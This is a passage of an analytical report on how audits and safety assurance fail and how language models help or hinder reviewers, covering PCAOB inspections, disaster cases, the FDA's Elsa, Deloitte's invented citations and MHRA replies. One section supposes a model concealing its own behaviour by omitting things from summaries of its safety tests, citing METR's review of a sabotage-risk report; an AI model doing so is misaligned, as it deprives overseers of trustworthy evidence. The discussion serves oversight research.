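George Kramer, who worked in the PCAOB's legal office for 12 years, argued on the CLS Blue Sky Blog in September 2026 that the Big Four's rate of deficient audits had fallen too steeply to accept without question. If the rate had followed its trend since 2022, it would have reached 17 per cent in 2025, or 14 per cent if the trend starts in 2023. About 36 to 44 of the 256 audits inspected would then have been deficient, but the reports list 20. Kramer would have expected the decline to slow as the rate neared zero, but it sped up. He puts the probability that chance explains the fall at 1 in 14,000. He also raises the possibility that inspectors changed how they picked the audits, which this calculation can't rule out.

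Kramer suspects that the PCAOB has become more lenient. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees it, had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget and staff. He is also suspicious because the new reports had three different dates between 21 May and 22 July 2026, while the previous year's four reports all had the same date. Firms can challenge a draft report, so the board may have spent those weeks considering objections and removing findings. Kramer concedes that this is speculation, because the law keeps the process confidential.

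Some of the timing weakens his argument. Ho reported that the acting chair said in September 2025 that deficiency rates were falling again, and most of the new board took office only in February 2026. Bloomberg Law's *EY Touts Audit Turnaround in Pending Inspection Results* (2025) reported that, days after the chair's remark, EY forecast a rate below 10 per cent, which would mean at most six deficient audits out of the 64 inspected. EY had 18 the year before and three in the published report. If its forecast reflected what inspectors had found by then, later intervention could have removed about three findings, a small part of the improvement, although EY may have been expecting to get some findings withdrawn. The Big Four's rate was also only 12 per cent in 2020, so 8 per cent is less surprising than it seems when compared only with rates since 2022.

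The Center for Audit Quality (CAQ), which speaks for auditors of listed companies, had already given its view in August in *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026). It regards the results as real progress and adds that deficiencies rarely mean the accounts were wrong, since only one of 312 audits inspected in 2025 led a company to restate its accounts. This is somewhat reassuring, but a company restates its accounts only after someone finds the error. The CAQ also cautions that inspected audits are not a representative sample and that results may not be comparable from year to year. If so, the fall in deficiencies is also weak evidence of progress.

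Figures that the PCAOB published in October don't fit the two simplest versions of Kramer's suspicion, that the regulator favoured only the most powerful firms or that it went easy on everyone. The deficiency rate at the smaller US firms that it inspects every year fell from 52 to 18 per cent, as Jha reports, though favouring only the most powerful firms should have helped these firms little. The rate at foreign members of the global networks rose from 24 to 26 per cent, when leniency towards everyone should have lowered it. Audit regulators around the world also reported slightly more audits with findings in 2025, according to Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems*. The fall in deficiency rates seems to have happened mainly in the United States, and the public data can't show how much of it was due to better auditing.

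The fall cannot be attributed to language models. EY attributes its result to a billion-dollar investment that included AI, but its technology chief told CFO Dive that it introduced generative AI only in 2026, too late to affect the audits that inspectors saw. In *Our commitment to audit quality*, D'Egidio and Link write that EY also simplified its methods, moved work to earlier in the year and invested in training over the same period. EY kept no comparison group of audits on the old system, so the effect of older forms of AI cannot be separated from that of the other changes. PCAOB staff linked the smaller improvement in 2024 to ordinary causes, including more in-person work, more training for junior staff and closer supervision.

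The PCAOB's new board plans to inspect firms' overall systems of quality control instead of looking for deficiencies in particular audits, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*. If it does, the series of deficiency findings could end just as firms start using language models widely, which would make the comparison harder.

### What a reader of the file could have seen

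How much a model could help depends partly on whether someone reading the file could have noticed the problem. Regulators don't sort deficiencies this way, but it can be done from the examples they publish. The first three rows below use examples from the PCAOB's staff update.

| Kind of failure | Example | What the file shows |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction or missing step | The team found data in its revenue analysis that had nothing to do with revenue, but did not follow this up | The stray data, and no explanation |
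| Evidence never gathered | The team used the company's list of stock without testing whether it was complete | The list, but not the goods missing from it |
| Control not tested | The team did not find out what a manager had checked before approving a forecast | The approval, but not the thinking behind it |
| False evidence | Someone forged a bank's confirmation of a balance | A document that looks normal |

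Language models are best suited to finding failures of the first kind. Some audit teams wrote down what would make an accounting entry suspicious, then left entries that met those criteria out of their tests. Others tested a control partway through the year and did nothing to cover the remaining months. A careful reader has enough information to spot both failures, and a model could check the sample against the criteria in minutes. This is close to the review task in *FinancialAuditBench*, where the best model removed a little over half of the errors.

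Evidence that nobody gathered is harder to deal with. According to Ho and Flook, the most common Part I.A deficiencies at both BDO and Grant Thornton in 2025 concerned tests of estimates and tests of the data or reports that auditors relied on. The payroll company's personnel list is one such report. A model that reads the auditor's working papers can flag that nobody tested the list for completeness, but someone still has to get the account directory.

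Estimates fall between the two. The FRC's *Annual Review of Audit Quality 2026* (2026) gives the best frequencies because, for each area, it divides the number of inspections with findings by the number that covered that area.

| Area of the audit | Inspections with findings, 2025/26 | 2024/25 |
|---|---|---|
| Impairment (whether assets have lost value) | 49% | 47% |
| Ethics and independence | 36% | 53% |
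| Provisions, including expected loan losses | 30% | 50% |
| Value of investments, property and financial assets | 29% | 33% |
| Inventory | 26% | 48% |
| Revenue | 24% | 19% |

Many of these findings were minor. The FRC rated 79 per cent of the 116 audits it inspected as good or needing only limited improvements, and three audits as needing significant improvements. The two regulators' rates are not comparable, because the FRC's grades measure something different from the PCAOB's Part I.A.

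The impairment findings were mostly about how well auditors had evaluated and challenged management's key assumptions. Suppose a company values a factory on the assumption that sales will grow by 8 per cent a year, but sales fell last year. A model can compare the forecast with that result, but the auditor still has to press the finance director for an explanation and decide whether to believe it. Firms told the FRC that auditors who failed to do this had often relied on the previous year's work, looked for confirmation or underestimated how much evidence they needed. A model that starts from last year's file could easily reinforce auditors' reliance on earlier work.

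Controls often leave even less written evidence. A manager's signature on a forecast may look the same whether the review took ten minutes or two days. The auditor has to ask what the manager compared the forecast with, what would have made the manager reject it, and whether the manager has ever rejected one. A language model could suggest these questions, but it can't answer them from the signature alone.

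False evidence rarely appears in inspection data because inspectors read the auditor's papers and don't check the client's records themselves, so its frequency is unknown. A well-known case is Wirecard, a German payments company that collapsed in 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion supposedly held in banks in the Philippines probably did not exist. The Financial Times reported that for several years before the collapse, Wirecard's auditor, EY, had relied on documents from a trustee and from Wirecard itself instead of confirming large balances directly with a bank in Singapore. Asking the bank would have helped more than reading those documents more carefully.

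Inspection records make reading documents look more useful than it is, because inspectors work mainly from documents and so find the failures that show up in them. A firm that trained a model to predict PCAOB findings might get fewer findings while its auditors still accepted forged documents.

### A safety case that assumed safety

Safety audits have no inspection series like the PCAOB's, so most of the evidence comes from investigations after disasters. Investigators see only the failures, so they can explain how audits fail but can't estimate how often.

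In September 2006 an RAF Nimrod, an ageing reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after mid-air refuelling, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had most likely leaked onto a hot air duct. BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence had finished a safety case for the aircraft the year before, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser.

Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the people involved had generally assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for about 30 years, and had treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm this. BAE left 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and 30 per cent "unclassified", and did not disclose how many remained when it handed over its work. It had not properly assessed the hazard of a fire started by the hot duct. QinetiQ supported the work without reading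 BAE's reports, and the ministry's team later rated the fire hazard as tolerable.

Counting the open hazards would have shown that the analysis was unfinished, and a model could have done this if asked to list every hazard without a completed assessment. The count would not have shown how likely a fire was, but it would have made it much harder for the reviewers to sign.

A vaguer request, such as asking a model to summarise why the Nimrod was safe, might have failed because the model could have produced a fluent account of the aircraft's long service. Liu and Gao found that, with computer code, a model may accept a false assurance that it could refute if asked to check. A Nimrod reviewer would have had to doubt the safety claim first, then ask for evidence against it.

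### Certificates issued shortly before disasters

In August 2012 the Italian company RINA certified the Ali Enterprises clothing factory in Karachi under SA8000, a standard for working conditions that covers health and safety. RINA based the certificate on an inspection by a local subcontractor. About three weeks after the certification, a fire killed more than 250 people at the factory. Many could not get out because of locked exits and barred windows. A Pakistani court later convicted two men of arson, but the arson does not excuse the locked exits.

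A reviewer in Italy could have reread the inspection report without learning whether the doors opened on an ordinary working day. If the report described clear exits, a language model would have had no better way to find out. An independent inspector needed to arrive unannounced and try the doors. A model might at most have helped choose which factories to visit, for example by comparing inspection reports with workers' complaints.

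At the Brumadinho dam in Brazil, the warning was in the engineers' own calculations. The dam, which held back waste from an iron mine owned by Vale, collapsed in January 2019 and killed 270 people. Four months earlier, the Brazilian subsidiary of TÜV SÜD, a German certification company, had declared it stable. The subsidiary's engineers had calculated a safety factor of 1.09 for one way the dam could suddenly fail. At 1.0, the forces pushing the dam towards collapse equal its strength. Vale's own expert panel had recommended at least 1.3.

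In an email that investigators later obtained, one of the engineers wrote months beforehand that the dam would probably miss the threshold and that, strictly speaking, they could not sign. He also expected Vale to press them about whether they would sign. A model could have pointed out that 1.09 was below the threshold of 1.3, but the engineers already knew this.

### Changing who chooses and pays the auditor

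In disasters like these, it is hard to separate the effect of incentives from incompetence or bad luck. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and a colleague separated them with a randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Gujarat requires many polluting factories to have a private auditor measure their emissions every year. Each factory normally chooses and pays its own auditor, so an auditor who reports a violation risks losing a customer.

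The researchers worked with the state's regulator and 473 factories. About half kept the normal system. For the others, the researchers changed several things together:

- They assigned auditors to factories at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
- They sent independent engineers to repeat some of the measurements.
- In the second year, they also paid auditors according to their accuracy.

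Under the normal system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but independent measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Many of the auditors' readings clustered just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. The factories also polluted less, and the dirtiest ones made the largest cuts.

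Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so they clearly knew how to measure smoke. The researchers introduced the changes together, so the trial can't show whether the choice of auditor, the source of the fee or the repeat measurements mattered most. The auditors in the trial took measurements themselves, and accountants who test a client's records may respond differently.

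A regulator who used a model to analyse all the reports together could have noticed that the false ones were suspicious, because hundreds of them gave readings just under the limit. A single such reading would have been unremarkable. To find out which factories were over the limit, she would still have had to send someone with an instrument. Auditors who learned of the analysis could also have started to invent more varied numbers.

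### Which failures better reading could fix

Better reading is most likely to fix failures where the evidence is in the file and the reviewer wants to know what it shows. These include the contradictions and skipped steps that PCAOB inspectors found and, if the reviewer asks the right question, the hazards left open in the Nimrod safety case. They also include some problems with estimates, at least up to the point where the auditor has to confront management.

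Audits of listed companies already go through an engagement quality review. In 2024 the PCAOB issued decisions, covering 101 inspection reports, on whether firms had addressed earlier criticisms of their quality control. About a third of the decisions went against the firm, and engagement quality review was the area that firms most often failed to fix. Too little reading may be only part of the problem. A language model could help a reviewer who is short of time, but it would help less when the reviewer gets the file on the last evening and knows that the partner has already promised the client an opinion.

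When the auditor lacks access to evidence, a model can still help her decide what to ask for. It could flag that nobody tested the personnel list, that the bank never replied directly, or that the only evidence about the exits comes from one pre-announced visit. These findings are useful only if she has the time and authority to obtain the directory, write to the bank or visit the factory. If she doesn't, the honest course is to qualify her opinion or refuse to sign.

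Bad incentives are harder to fix with a model, because the person who has them usually controls the model. An auditor in Gujarat who wanted a reading below the limit could have ignored a model's warning or left it out of the report. The warning would be more effective if it also went to someone the factory does not pay.

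## Observed use by audit firms, regulators and AI developers, and reported failures

Audit firms and regulators already use AI to read evidence, but they mostly publish how many people use it, not how many defects it finds or misses. Three failures from 2025 and 2026 are better documented. In each case, an outsider found that material written with a model's help was wrong or incomplete, and official correspondence records how the problem was discovered.

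### What the largest UK audit firms measure

The FRC's *Thematic Review* (2025) examined how the six largest UK audit firms (BDO, Deloitte, EY, Forvis Mazars, KPMG and PwC) approve and monitor the software their auditors use. None of the firms formally measured whether the software improved their audits. They mostly counted how many teams used the more popular tools, typically to manage licences, and one firm compared usage with a target. These figures could rise while audits got worse, because an auditor who accepts everything a tool produces counts as a user just as much as one who catches its mistakes.

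Firms sometimes noted a tool's role when they investigated why an audit had gone wrong. To judge whether the tool contributed, they would also need to know how often teams used it in audits that went well. If teams used it in 60 per cent of the failed audits and 60 per cent of the others, it probably had little effect on whether audits failed.

Most of the tools were not language models. Accountancy Age's *Big accountancy firms fail to monitor AI's impact on audit quality* (2025) reports that KPMG's software scores millions of transactions and flags unusual ones, and that Deloitte uses AI to help review board minutes and complex contracts. The FRC collected its evidence in 2024, when the firms used generative AI only for chatbots and similar productivity tools. They may have started to measure the effect of newer tools since then.

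All six firms tested tools before releasing them, for example by comparing a tool's output with the output they expected. These tests didn't check whether the input data was complete and accurate. The firms left that to each audit team, and some of the approval forms didn't mention this duty. A tool could therefore pass every test and still miss the contractors in the payroll audit.

Most firms repeated the approval only when a tool changed, and generally relied on the person in charge of the tool to notice changes. Two firms asked those in charge to confirm once a year whether anything significant had changed, and one required a new approval at least every three years. This may work for software that the firm updates itself, but if a supplier replaces the language model behind a tool, the tool may look the same to the auditor and make different mistakes.

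The firms accepted that AI brought risks that their approval process might not cover, and they planned to extend it. The FRC urged them to do so as soon as possible. (Its 2026 guidance leaves the amount of checking to professional judgement, according to ACCA's *FRC guidance on AI tools in audit engagements*.)

Firms also generally did not check whether teams used only approved software. They relied on measures such as blocking downloads, which may not stop an auditor from pasting a contract into a chatbot's website. In the peer-review trial at ICML, more than a fifth of the reviewers who were told not to use language models admitted to using one anyway.

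The FRC itself used AI for a simpler job, converting the thematic review from a PDF into a web page. It warns readers that nobody checked the result and that only the PDF is authoritative. This leaves the checking to readers, few of whom are likely to compare the two versions line by line.

### The FDA's assistant, Elsa

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell new drugs and many medical devices, largely by reviewing evidence the companies submit. In June 2025 it gave its staff Elsa, an assistant built on a language model. Elsa's intended uses include summarising reports of side effects, comparing labels, reviewing plans for clinical trials and identifying factories to inspect first (Athni, 2026, *US Food and Drug Administration Shifts to AI-Enhanced Regulatory Review*).

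At first, staff had to upload the documents they wanted Elsa to read. In May 2026 the FDA launched Elsa 4.0 and began connecting it to HALO, a platform that combines more than 40 of the agency's data systems. Athni gives the example of a reviewer assessing a new surgical implant, who could search earlier applications, clinical evidence and injury reports all at once.

Using Elsa to search both a company's application and the agency's own records could help find omissions that are impossible to find from one file, such as an injury that the company left out but the agency already has a report of. But if Elsa doesn't retrieve that report, its answer won't show that the report was missed.

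About 6,000 employees a week used Elsa soon after its launch, according to RAPS's *FDA* (2025). By December the FDA said more than 70 per cent of staff were using it, according to Mendez's *FDA Deploys Agentic AI Capabilities for Agency Employees* (2025). These figures cover every kind of use, from writing up a meeting to looking for flaws in a clinical trial. Marty Makary, the commissioner at the time, told CNN that most staff used Elsa to organise their work, for example to find studies and summarise meetings, according to NOTUS's *'They Have To Figure Out If They Can Trust The Software'*.

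Mendez also reports that the FDA introduced AI agents in December 2025 for tasks including premarket product reviews, inspections and "review validation". Agents that validate a review may miss the same defects as the AI tool that helped write it if both use the same underlying model.

(The FDA (2026) now uses the term "Super Intelligence" for AI, following an executive order, so its newer documents may not mention "artificial intelligence" at all.)

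### Who checks Elsa's answers

When the FDA launched Elsa 4.0, it said that human experts verify all inputs, analyses and uses of the output. The announcement gave no error rate for Elsa or for the experts who check it.

A year earlier, Jeremy Walsh, then the agency's chief AI officer, had said that one reason for confidence in Elsa was that it has to cite its sources when it works from a library of documents. He first claimed that it therefore could not hallucinate (invent information), but later told RAPS that it could when staff used it without a library. Even with a library, a required citation gives staff a source to check but does not guarantee that the source supports the answer. The dermatologists in Chanda's experiment often followed wrong advice when they thought a cited passage supported it.

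Walsh's other reason was that work at the FDA passes through several layers of people, so an error is unlikely to get out. But the layers are not independent, because a manager who reads a reviewer's memo may never open the trial report behind it. If they were independent, and five people each caught half of the errors, only about 3 per cent would survive (0.5 to the fifth power).

Staff gave mixed accounts of Elsa in the first two months. One reviewer told RAPS (2025) that they uploaded test reports, asked Elsa questions about them, and had it compare the reports with international standards to look for deviations. The reviewer then confirmed the answers. Comparing a document with an outside standard is promising because it can reveal a test that the company never did.

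CNN interviewed six current and former FDA employees in July 2025, according to Gizmodo. Three described Elsa, the agency's generative AI tool, as helpful for tasks such as meeting notes and summaries. Three said it invented studies, and Engadget's *FDA employees say the agency's Elsa generative AI hallucinates entire studies* quotes one of them: "Anything that you don't have time to double-check is unreliable." Futurism reports that another employee complained of losing time because Elsa required extra vigilance. An employee told NOTUS that they had asked for a link to a legal provision they knew existed and received a broken one.

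These are opinions and anecdotes from a handful of people in an agency of thousands. People with a grievance may be more willing to talk to reporters, and officials who launched a tool are more likely to praise it. The complaints are also from 2025, and Elsa has since moved from Anthropic's Claude to Google's Gemini. Employees said that Elsa couldn't answer how many times a company had applied for approval, but its access to HALO may have fixed that.

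The complaint about lost time raises a problem that a better model would reduce but not remove. Elsa saves time only to the extent that a reviewer is willing to leave possible omissions unchecked. Suppose she needs an hour to read a test report. Asking Elsa a question and opening the pages it cites might take ten minutes, which saves her 50. If she also wants to be sure that Elsa overlooked nothing, she still has to read the report, and the job takes 70 minutes.

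Staff shortages make that choice harder because they increase the need for a tool that reads quickly while leaving less time to check its output. Athni reports that the government dismissed about 3,500 FDA employees in April 2025 and started to rehire some of them the next month, and warns that cuts like these could leave too few people to verify Elsa's output. Bilodeau (2026) reports in *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* that the agency still had more than 1,000 open jobs in November 2026.

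It is also unclear who at the FDA is responsible for the quality of these tools. By July 2026 Makary, Walsh and the acting chief information officer had all left, according to Bilodeau's *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (2026). The acting commissioner said that AI remained a top priority. Tala Fakhouri, an executive who works on AI and regulatory strategy, told Bilodeau that the leadership and governance of the agency-wide effort were now unclear. Someone would have to be responsible for measuring Elsa's miss rate, especially after each change of model.

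Companies can respond to Elsa by using AI themselves. *Report From FDLI Annual Meeting* (Turow, 2026) tells companies that the FDA will apply AI to their submissions and suggests running drafts through AI before filing. This should remove some honest mistakes, such as figures that differ between chapters. It also lets a company polish a draft to get a better review from a model without improving the evidence, as Baumann and colleagues did with research papers.

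### Choosing where to send inspectors

In April 2026 the FDA began a trial of one-day inspections, meant to supplement its longer standard ones. AI helps choose the sites by identifying those that seem low-risk, according to *FDA's Elsa at Eleven Months* (Sidley). The criteria reportedly include product type, past inspection results and how the site operates. An inspector who finds something worrying can stay longer. Inspectors had completed more than 40 one-day inspections by the time Sidley wrote.

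Unlike the low-scoring contracts in the FRC's example, these sites are still checked by a person. But the inspector has only one day at a factory that the AI has rated low-risk, and both the short visit and the rating may affect how thoroughly she inspects it. The AI also relies partly on old inspections, so it may miss new problems.

The FDA could test the ratings by having inspectors do standard inspections at a random sample of sites rated low-risk, without telling them the rating. The sample would have to be fairly large, because even if 40 such inspections found no serious problems, the true share of low-rated sites with serious problems could still be as high as about 7 per cent (the upper limit of a one-sided 95 per cent confidence interval).

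### AI developers and the evidence about their own models

AI developers write documents much like safety cases when they argue that a new model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. They also have some of the most capable models for reading documents, and strong reasons to use them. The obvious objection is circularity, because a model's faults can affect the evidence about those faults if the developer uses it to run safety tests on itself or to read thousands of pages of its own test records.

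This could happen without any intent to deceive. A model that treats bending a rule as acceptable may not flag a record of another copy bending it. A model that had learned to hide its behaviour would be a worse problem, because it could also deliberately leave things out of a summary. Using another company's model would solve only part of the problem, because models from different companies still share many errors.

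An outside reviewer who can read the original evidence is a better safeguard. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has reviewed several of Anthropic's arguments. In March 2026 Anthropic gave METR an unredacted report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage work or oversight. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic had generally represented the evidence clearly, but recommended more analysis in some places.

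METR was more critical of part of another Anthropic report, which argued that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6 or weaker models causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR wrote that it did not think the report "adequately supports its conclusion". In assurance cases, this kind of objection is called an undercutting defeater. It challenges the support for a conclusion without showing that the conclusion is false, so the risk may still be very low.

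METR updated its review to account for changes Anthropic planned to make to the report. METR (2026) promised another update if the published version contained other changes that materially affected its opinions. The exchange resembles the one between an auditor and a certifier, except that readers can see both the original and the revised criticism.

METR still depends on what developers give it. In a pilot study in February and March 2026, it assessed the risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. This helps readers judge what the published version leaves out, but METR can vouch only for material it has seen.

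The blogger Zvi (2026) noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had not used its power to request an external review of the company's August 2026 report. Anthropic announced outside assessors in October. In November, OpenAI did the same, and METR again reviewed Anthropic's risk reporting. How much such assessors reduce the circularity will depend on what they read. If they receive mainly summaries written by the developer's model, they will miss what the model left out. If people read a random sample of the original test records, the assessors could estimate how much the model had missed.

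### Invented references in an assurance review

The three failures below are examples of how things can go wrong. They cannot be used to estimate how often this happens, because outsiders hear about a failure only if somebody catches it and makes it public.

In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) hired Deloitte to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, an IT system that automates penalties for jobseekers. The department wanted to know whether the system was operating as intended. The contract was worth A$439,000, according to Storyboard18's *Deloitte to repay Australian govt over flawed $440,000 report aided by AI* (2025).

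In this work, Deloitte used language models both to review evidence and to write part of the report. In a letter released by the Department of Finance (2025), Deloitte said that DEWR had agreed to a tool based on ChatGPT for analysing the system's code. At the end of the project, the team also used ChatGPT and MyAssist, Deloitte's in-house assistant, to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format the citations.

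The second role probably seemed clerical, but completing a citation, unlike formatting one, requires supplying facts. Siddique's clerk workflow allows for this kind of slip from formatting to completing.

The final report, dated 4 July 2025, cited two books by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford that do not exist. It also cited a journal article by Carolyn Adams that nobody could find, and gave the wrong title for a real article by Terry Carney. An academic, Christopher Rudge, noticed the errors. Emails released by DEWR (2025) show that a journalist sent them to DEWR on 22 August. By then, Crawford had confirmed that she never wrote the books.

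Deloitte had reviewed the models' output before using it, but caught only some of the errors. Everyone on the team had received training that stressed checking output against the sources. In October the firm's chief executive apologised in a letter to the department and accepted that the team had not followed appropriate review processes (Deloitte, 2025). The case is therefore better evidence that people skip checks than that careful checks miss errors.

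Deloitte and DEWR also disagreed about whether Deloitte had disclosed the cause of the errors. Deloitte told the Department of Finance that it had informed DEWR. DEWR replied that nobody had told it AI was the cause, and noted that Deloitte had admitted breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI. DEWR asked Deloitte to repay the last instalment of A$97,587.11, a little over a fifth of the contract's value, and later confirmed that Deloitte would do so.

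In September Deloitte supplied a new version that corrected the references and the summary of the court case, and added a description of the code-analysis tool. Deloitte did not change its findings or recommendations. DEWR published a further corrected version in February 2026, according to its *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025).

The errors that became public were the ones a reader could check, for example by looking up a book in a library catalogue. Checking the analysis of the code would require access to the code. No public evidence shows that the model misread it, but if it did, an academic reading the report would have had little chance of noticing. The main assurance that the findings still stand comes from Deloitte itself.

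Public reports can give a distorted picture of how models fail, because outsiders catch invented references more easily than errors of analysis. Suppose that models produce ten of each, and that outsiders catch half of the invented references and a tenth of the errors of analysis. Newspapers would then report five invented references and one error of analysis, although the two are equally common and the errors of analysis may do more harm.

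### Procedures written by AI at a drug company

In October 2025, FDA investigators spent three days at Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a company in Michigan that made homeopathic drugs, including products for shingles and genital herpes. They found insects, leaves and filth in the building. The company had also released products without testing them for harmful microbes.

The owner told the investigators that she had used AI agents to write product specifications, company procedures and master production records, which set out how to make each product. Inspectors would normally examine these documents as evidence, and the company had not properly reviewed them.

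The investigators also found that the company had sold its drugs without process validation, which means showing that a manufacturing process reliably yields a product that meets its specifications. When they told the owner that the law required this, she said she hadn't known, because the AI agent had never told her. The FDA describes the conversation in its April warning letter, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), and calls the company's use of AI overreliance.

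The owner's explanation describes an omission error, though by someone preparing evidence rather than reviewing it. It doesn't establish that AI made the company less safe. Purolea had also relied on its suppliers' certificates without checking that their tests were reliable. An owner who knew so little about the rules might have missed the requirement without AI too, and she had an obvious reason to blame the software.

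Investigators caught the problems by visiting the factory and talking to the owner. No one could have found the insects by reading the procedures, but a reviewer with a list of the required records could have noticed that the validation records were missing. A model might have noticed this too, if someone had given it the regulations and asked which required records were missing. Checking for missing records is a better use of a model than asking it to write procedures and assuming that they cover everything.

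The letter was the fourth from the FDA to mention AI, according to NutraIngredients' *FDA warning letter surrounding herpes products underscores potential misuse of AI* (2026). Four letters are not enough to estimate how many companies write their records this way. Investigators learned about the AI at Purolea because the owner told them, and a company with cleaner premises and a less forthcoming owner might have gone unnoticed.

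### Replies to inspectors that cited nonexistent guidance

The UK's medicines regulator, the MHRA, inspects companies that make and test medicines. If an inspection finds deficiencies, the company has to explain in writing what caused them and how it will correct them. The MHRA relies partly on this reply to decide whether the problem is under control. In June 2026 it reported that some companies were using AI to write these replies. MHRA's *Use of AI for GXP inspection responses* (2026) describes replies that cited nonexistent MHRA guidance or irrelevant rules, and one reply of more than 90 pages that did not address the deficiencies.

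As at Purolea, the model had written the evidence, but this time the regulator's staff caught the errors while reading it. In one case, a reply about a serious deficiency that affected patient safety contained invented references and other false information. Specialists from several fields had to review the reply and go through the MHRA's earlier guidance. The review took more than 20 hours instead of about four, and delayed the correction of serious failures.

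Ten replies like that one would take at least 160 extra hours, or about four weeks of one inspector's working time. A company can now generate 90 pages in minutes, but someone at the regulator still has to read them. The MHRA could automate part of this work by keeping a complete index of its guidance and having a program check every reference against it before an inspector starts reading. The check would not catch a reply that cited real guidance but gave the wrong cause for a contaminated batch.

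The MHRA has not banned AI, but it requires companies to have experienced people review each reply and someone with authority sign it. It may reject replies that are inaccurate, incomplete or too long, and may also treat the company as a higher risk when planning future inspections. If a company volunteers that it used AI, inspectors will count this in its favour.

Voluntary disclosure probably won't reveal how common the problem is, because the companies that check their replies carefully risk the least by disclosing. The MHRA gives no number of cases and accepts that its warning signs, such as generic language and false references, can have causes other than AI. Its staff were also unusually well placed to catch these particular errors because they know the MHRA's guidance so well. They would find it much harder to recognise a plausible but false account of events on a factory floor they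 had visited once.

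## Current guidance for auditors compared with the evidence

The most detailed official advice on using language models in audits is the FRC's March 2026 guidance, written for the central teams that build and approve software at audit firms. It recommends most of the safeguards that researchers have tested, but gives no figures for how well any of them works.

### Three risks and four groups of safeguards

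The FRC describes three risks to audit quality. The first is that the tool's output is deficient because information is invented, omitted or distorted, the reasoning is faulty, or the output is inconsistent. The second is that the auditor misuses a sound output. For example, a tool might summarise only the leases in a set of contracts, and the auditor might mistake this for a summary of the whole contracts and not look for other obligations. The third is that the firm's own method lets auditors use the tool in a way that breaks auditing standards, for instance because the firm overestimates how well the tool finds risky contracts.

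The auditor's request can cause a deficient output. In one of the FRC's examples, an auditor asks a tool to compare each control with set criteria and combine the results, but not to look for weaknesses that several controls share. The overall rating may therefore be too favourable. The payroll company could have this problem if it used the same personnel list to close accounts and to review who still had access. Each control might look sound on its own, but both would miss the contractors.

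The FRC sorts the safeguards against deficient output into four groups: the design of the system, tests before release (which it calls certification), staff education and rules of use, and human review and oversight. A firm can rely more on some of these and less on others. For example, the FRC accepts that staff may review a tool's output less if the tool does consistently well in tests and they know how to use it, which makes the quality of the tests very important.

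The guidance covers only risks to the audits in which a firm uses the tool. The FRC mentions that people's expertise may erode over time, but treats this as a risk to the organisation and so does not cover it.

### Summarising board minutes

Auditors often read a client's board minutes to learn where the accounts might be wrong. In the FRC's worked example, an imaginary firm builds a tool to help. The tool first splits the minutes into numbered passages. A model then summarises each meeting, looks for themes across all the meetings, and combines the results. The firm prompts the model to include a matter when in doubt and to cite the numbered passage behind every statement.

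Suppose the payroll company's board met 12 times, and the July minutes record that a former contractor had opened a customer's records. If the summary mentions this, the auditor can open the cited passage and check it in a minute. She would also notice if the model had invented the incident, or had written that the board resolved it when the board only asked for a report. But if the summary leaves the incident out, she could check every reference, find them all correct, and still not know about it.

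Because the passages are numbered, a simple program could list every passage that the summary never cites. The FRC does not mention this partial remedy. If the minutes have 400 passages and the summary cites 90, the auditor can skim the other 310 for anything important. This would expose the July incident, but not an incident that the board never discussed or the secretary never wrote down.

The imaginary firm takes the safer course and requires the auditor to read the minutes herself. It considered using a more complex tool instead, but decided that current models were too uncertain. The tool therefore saves less time than it seems to, and is mainly useful for a second reading of the minutes.

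Even so, the example is a model-first review, because the summary is meant to focus the auditor's reading. If the summary leaves out July, she may skim the July minutes. The firm could have her read the minutes and note her concerns before she opens the summary. This would add little work, because she has to read the minutes anyway.

### Which texts bind and which advise

The FRC's guidance codifies good practice and leaves the human auditor accountable, as before, according to its *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026). The AICPA's practice aid of October 2026, *AI Considerations for Financial Statement Auditors*, is also advice. It has one part on clients' use of AI in their accounts and another on auditors' own use, as Umesh (2026) describes in *AICPA issues AI guidance for financial statement auditors*. Under the aid, partners should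 understand the tools their teams use, confirm that the firm has approved them and make sure staff use them properly. The AICPA still plans to add advice on evaluating evidence when a client uses AI, and more questions and answers on AI in the audit itself, as Bacudo (2026) reports in *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors*.

The binding rules contain little specifically about language models, but they do apply to the documents a model reads. A new paragraph of AS 1105 requires auditors to evaluate the reliability of outside information that a company passes on electronically, according to WICPA's *PCAOB publishes guidance related to audit evidence amendments* (2025). A typical example is a bank statement that the client forwards as a PDF. A model can extract the balance from it, but the text of a well-forged statement looks the same as that of a genuine one.

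The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB, 2026) is revising ISA 500, the international standard on audit evidence. Its proposals, published in August, set out principles rather than rules for particular technologies. *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026), by Australia's standard setter, the AUASB, summarises the main changes. Auditors would have to evaluate the relevance and reliability of information, where they now only have to consider them. The proposals list accuracy, completeness, authenticity, absence of bias and credibility as the attributes of reliability. Information would become audit evidence only after an auditor had applied audit procedures to it, which should discourage firms from filing a model's summary as evidence without testing it.

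| Text | Status in December 2026 | Whom it concerns |
|---|---|---|
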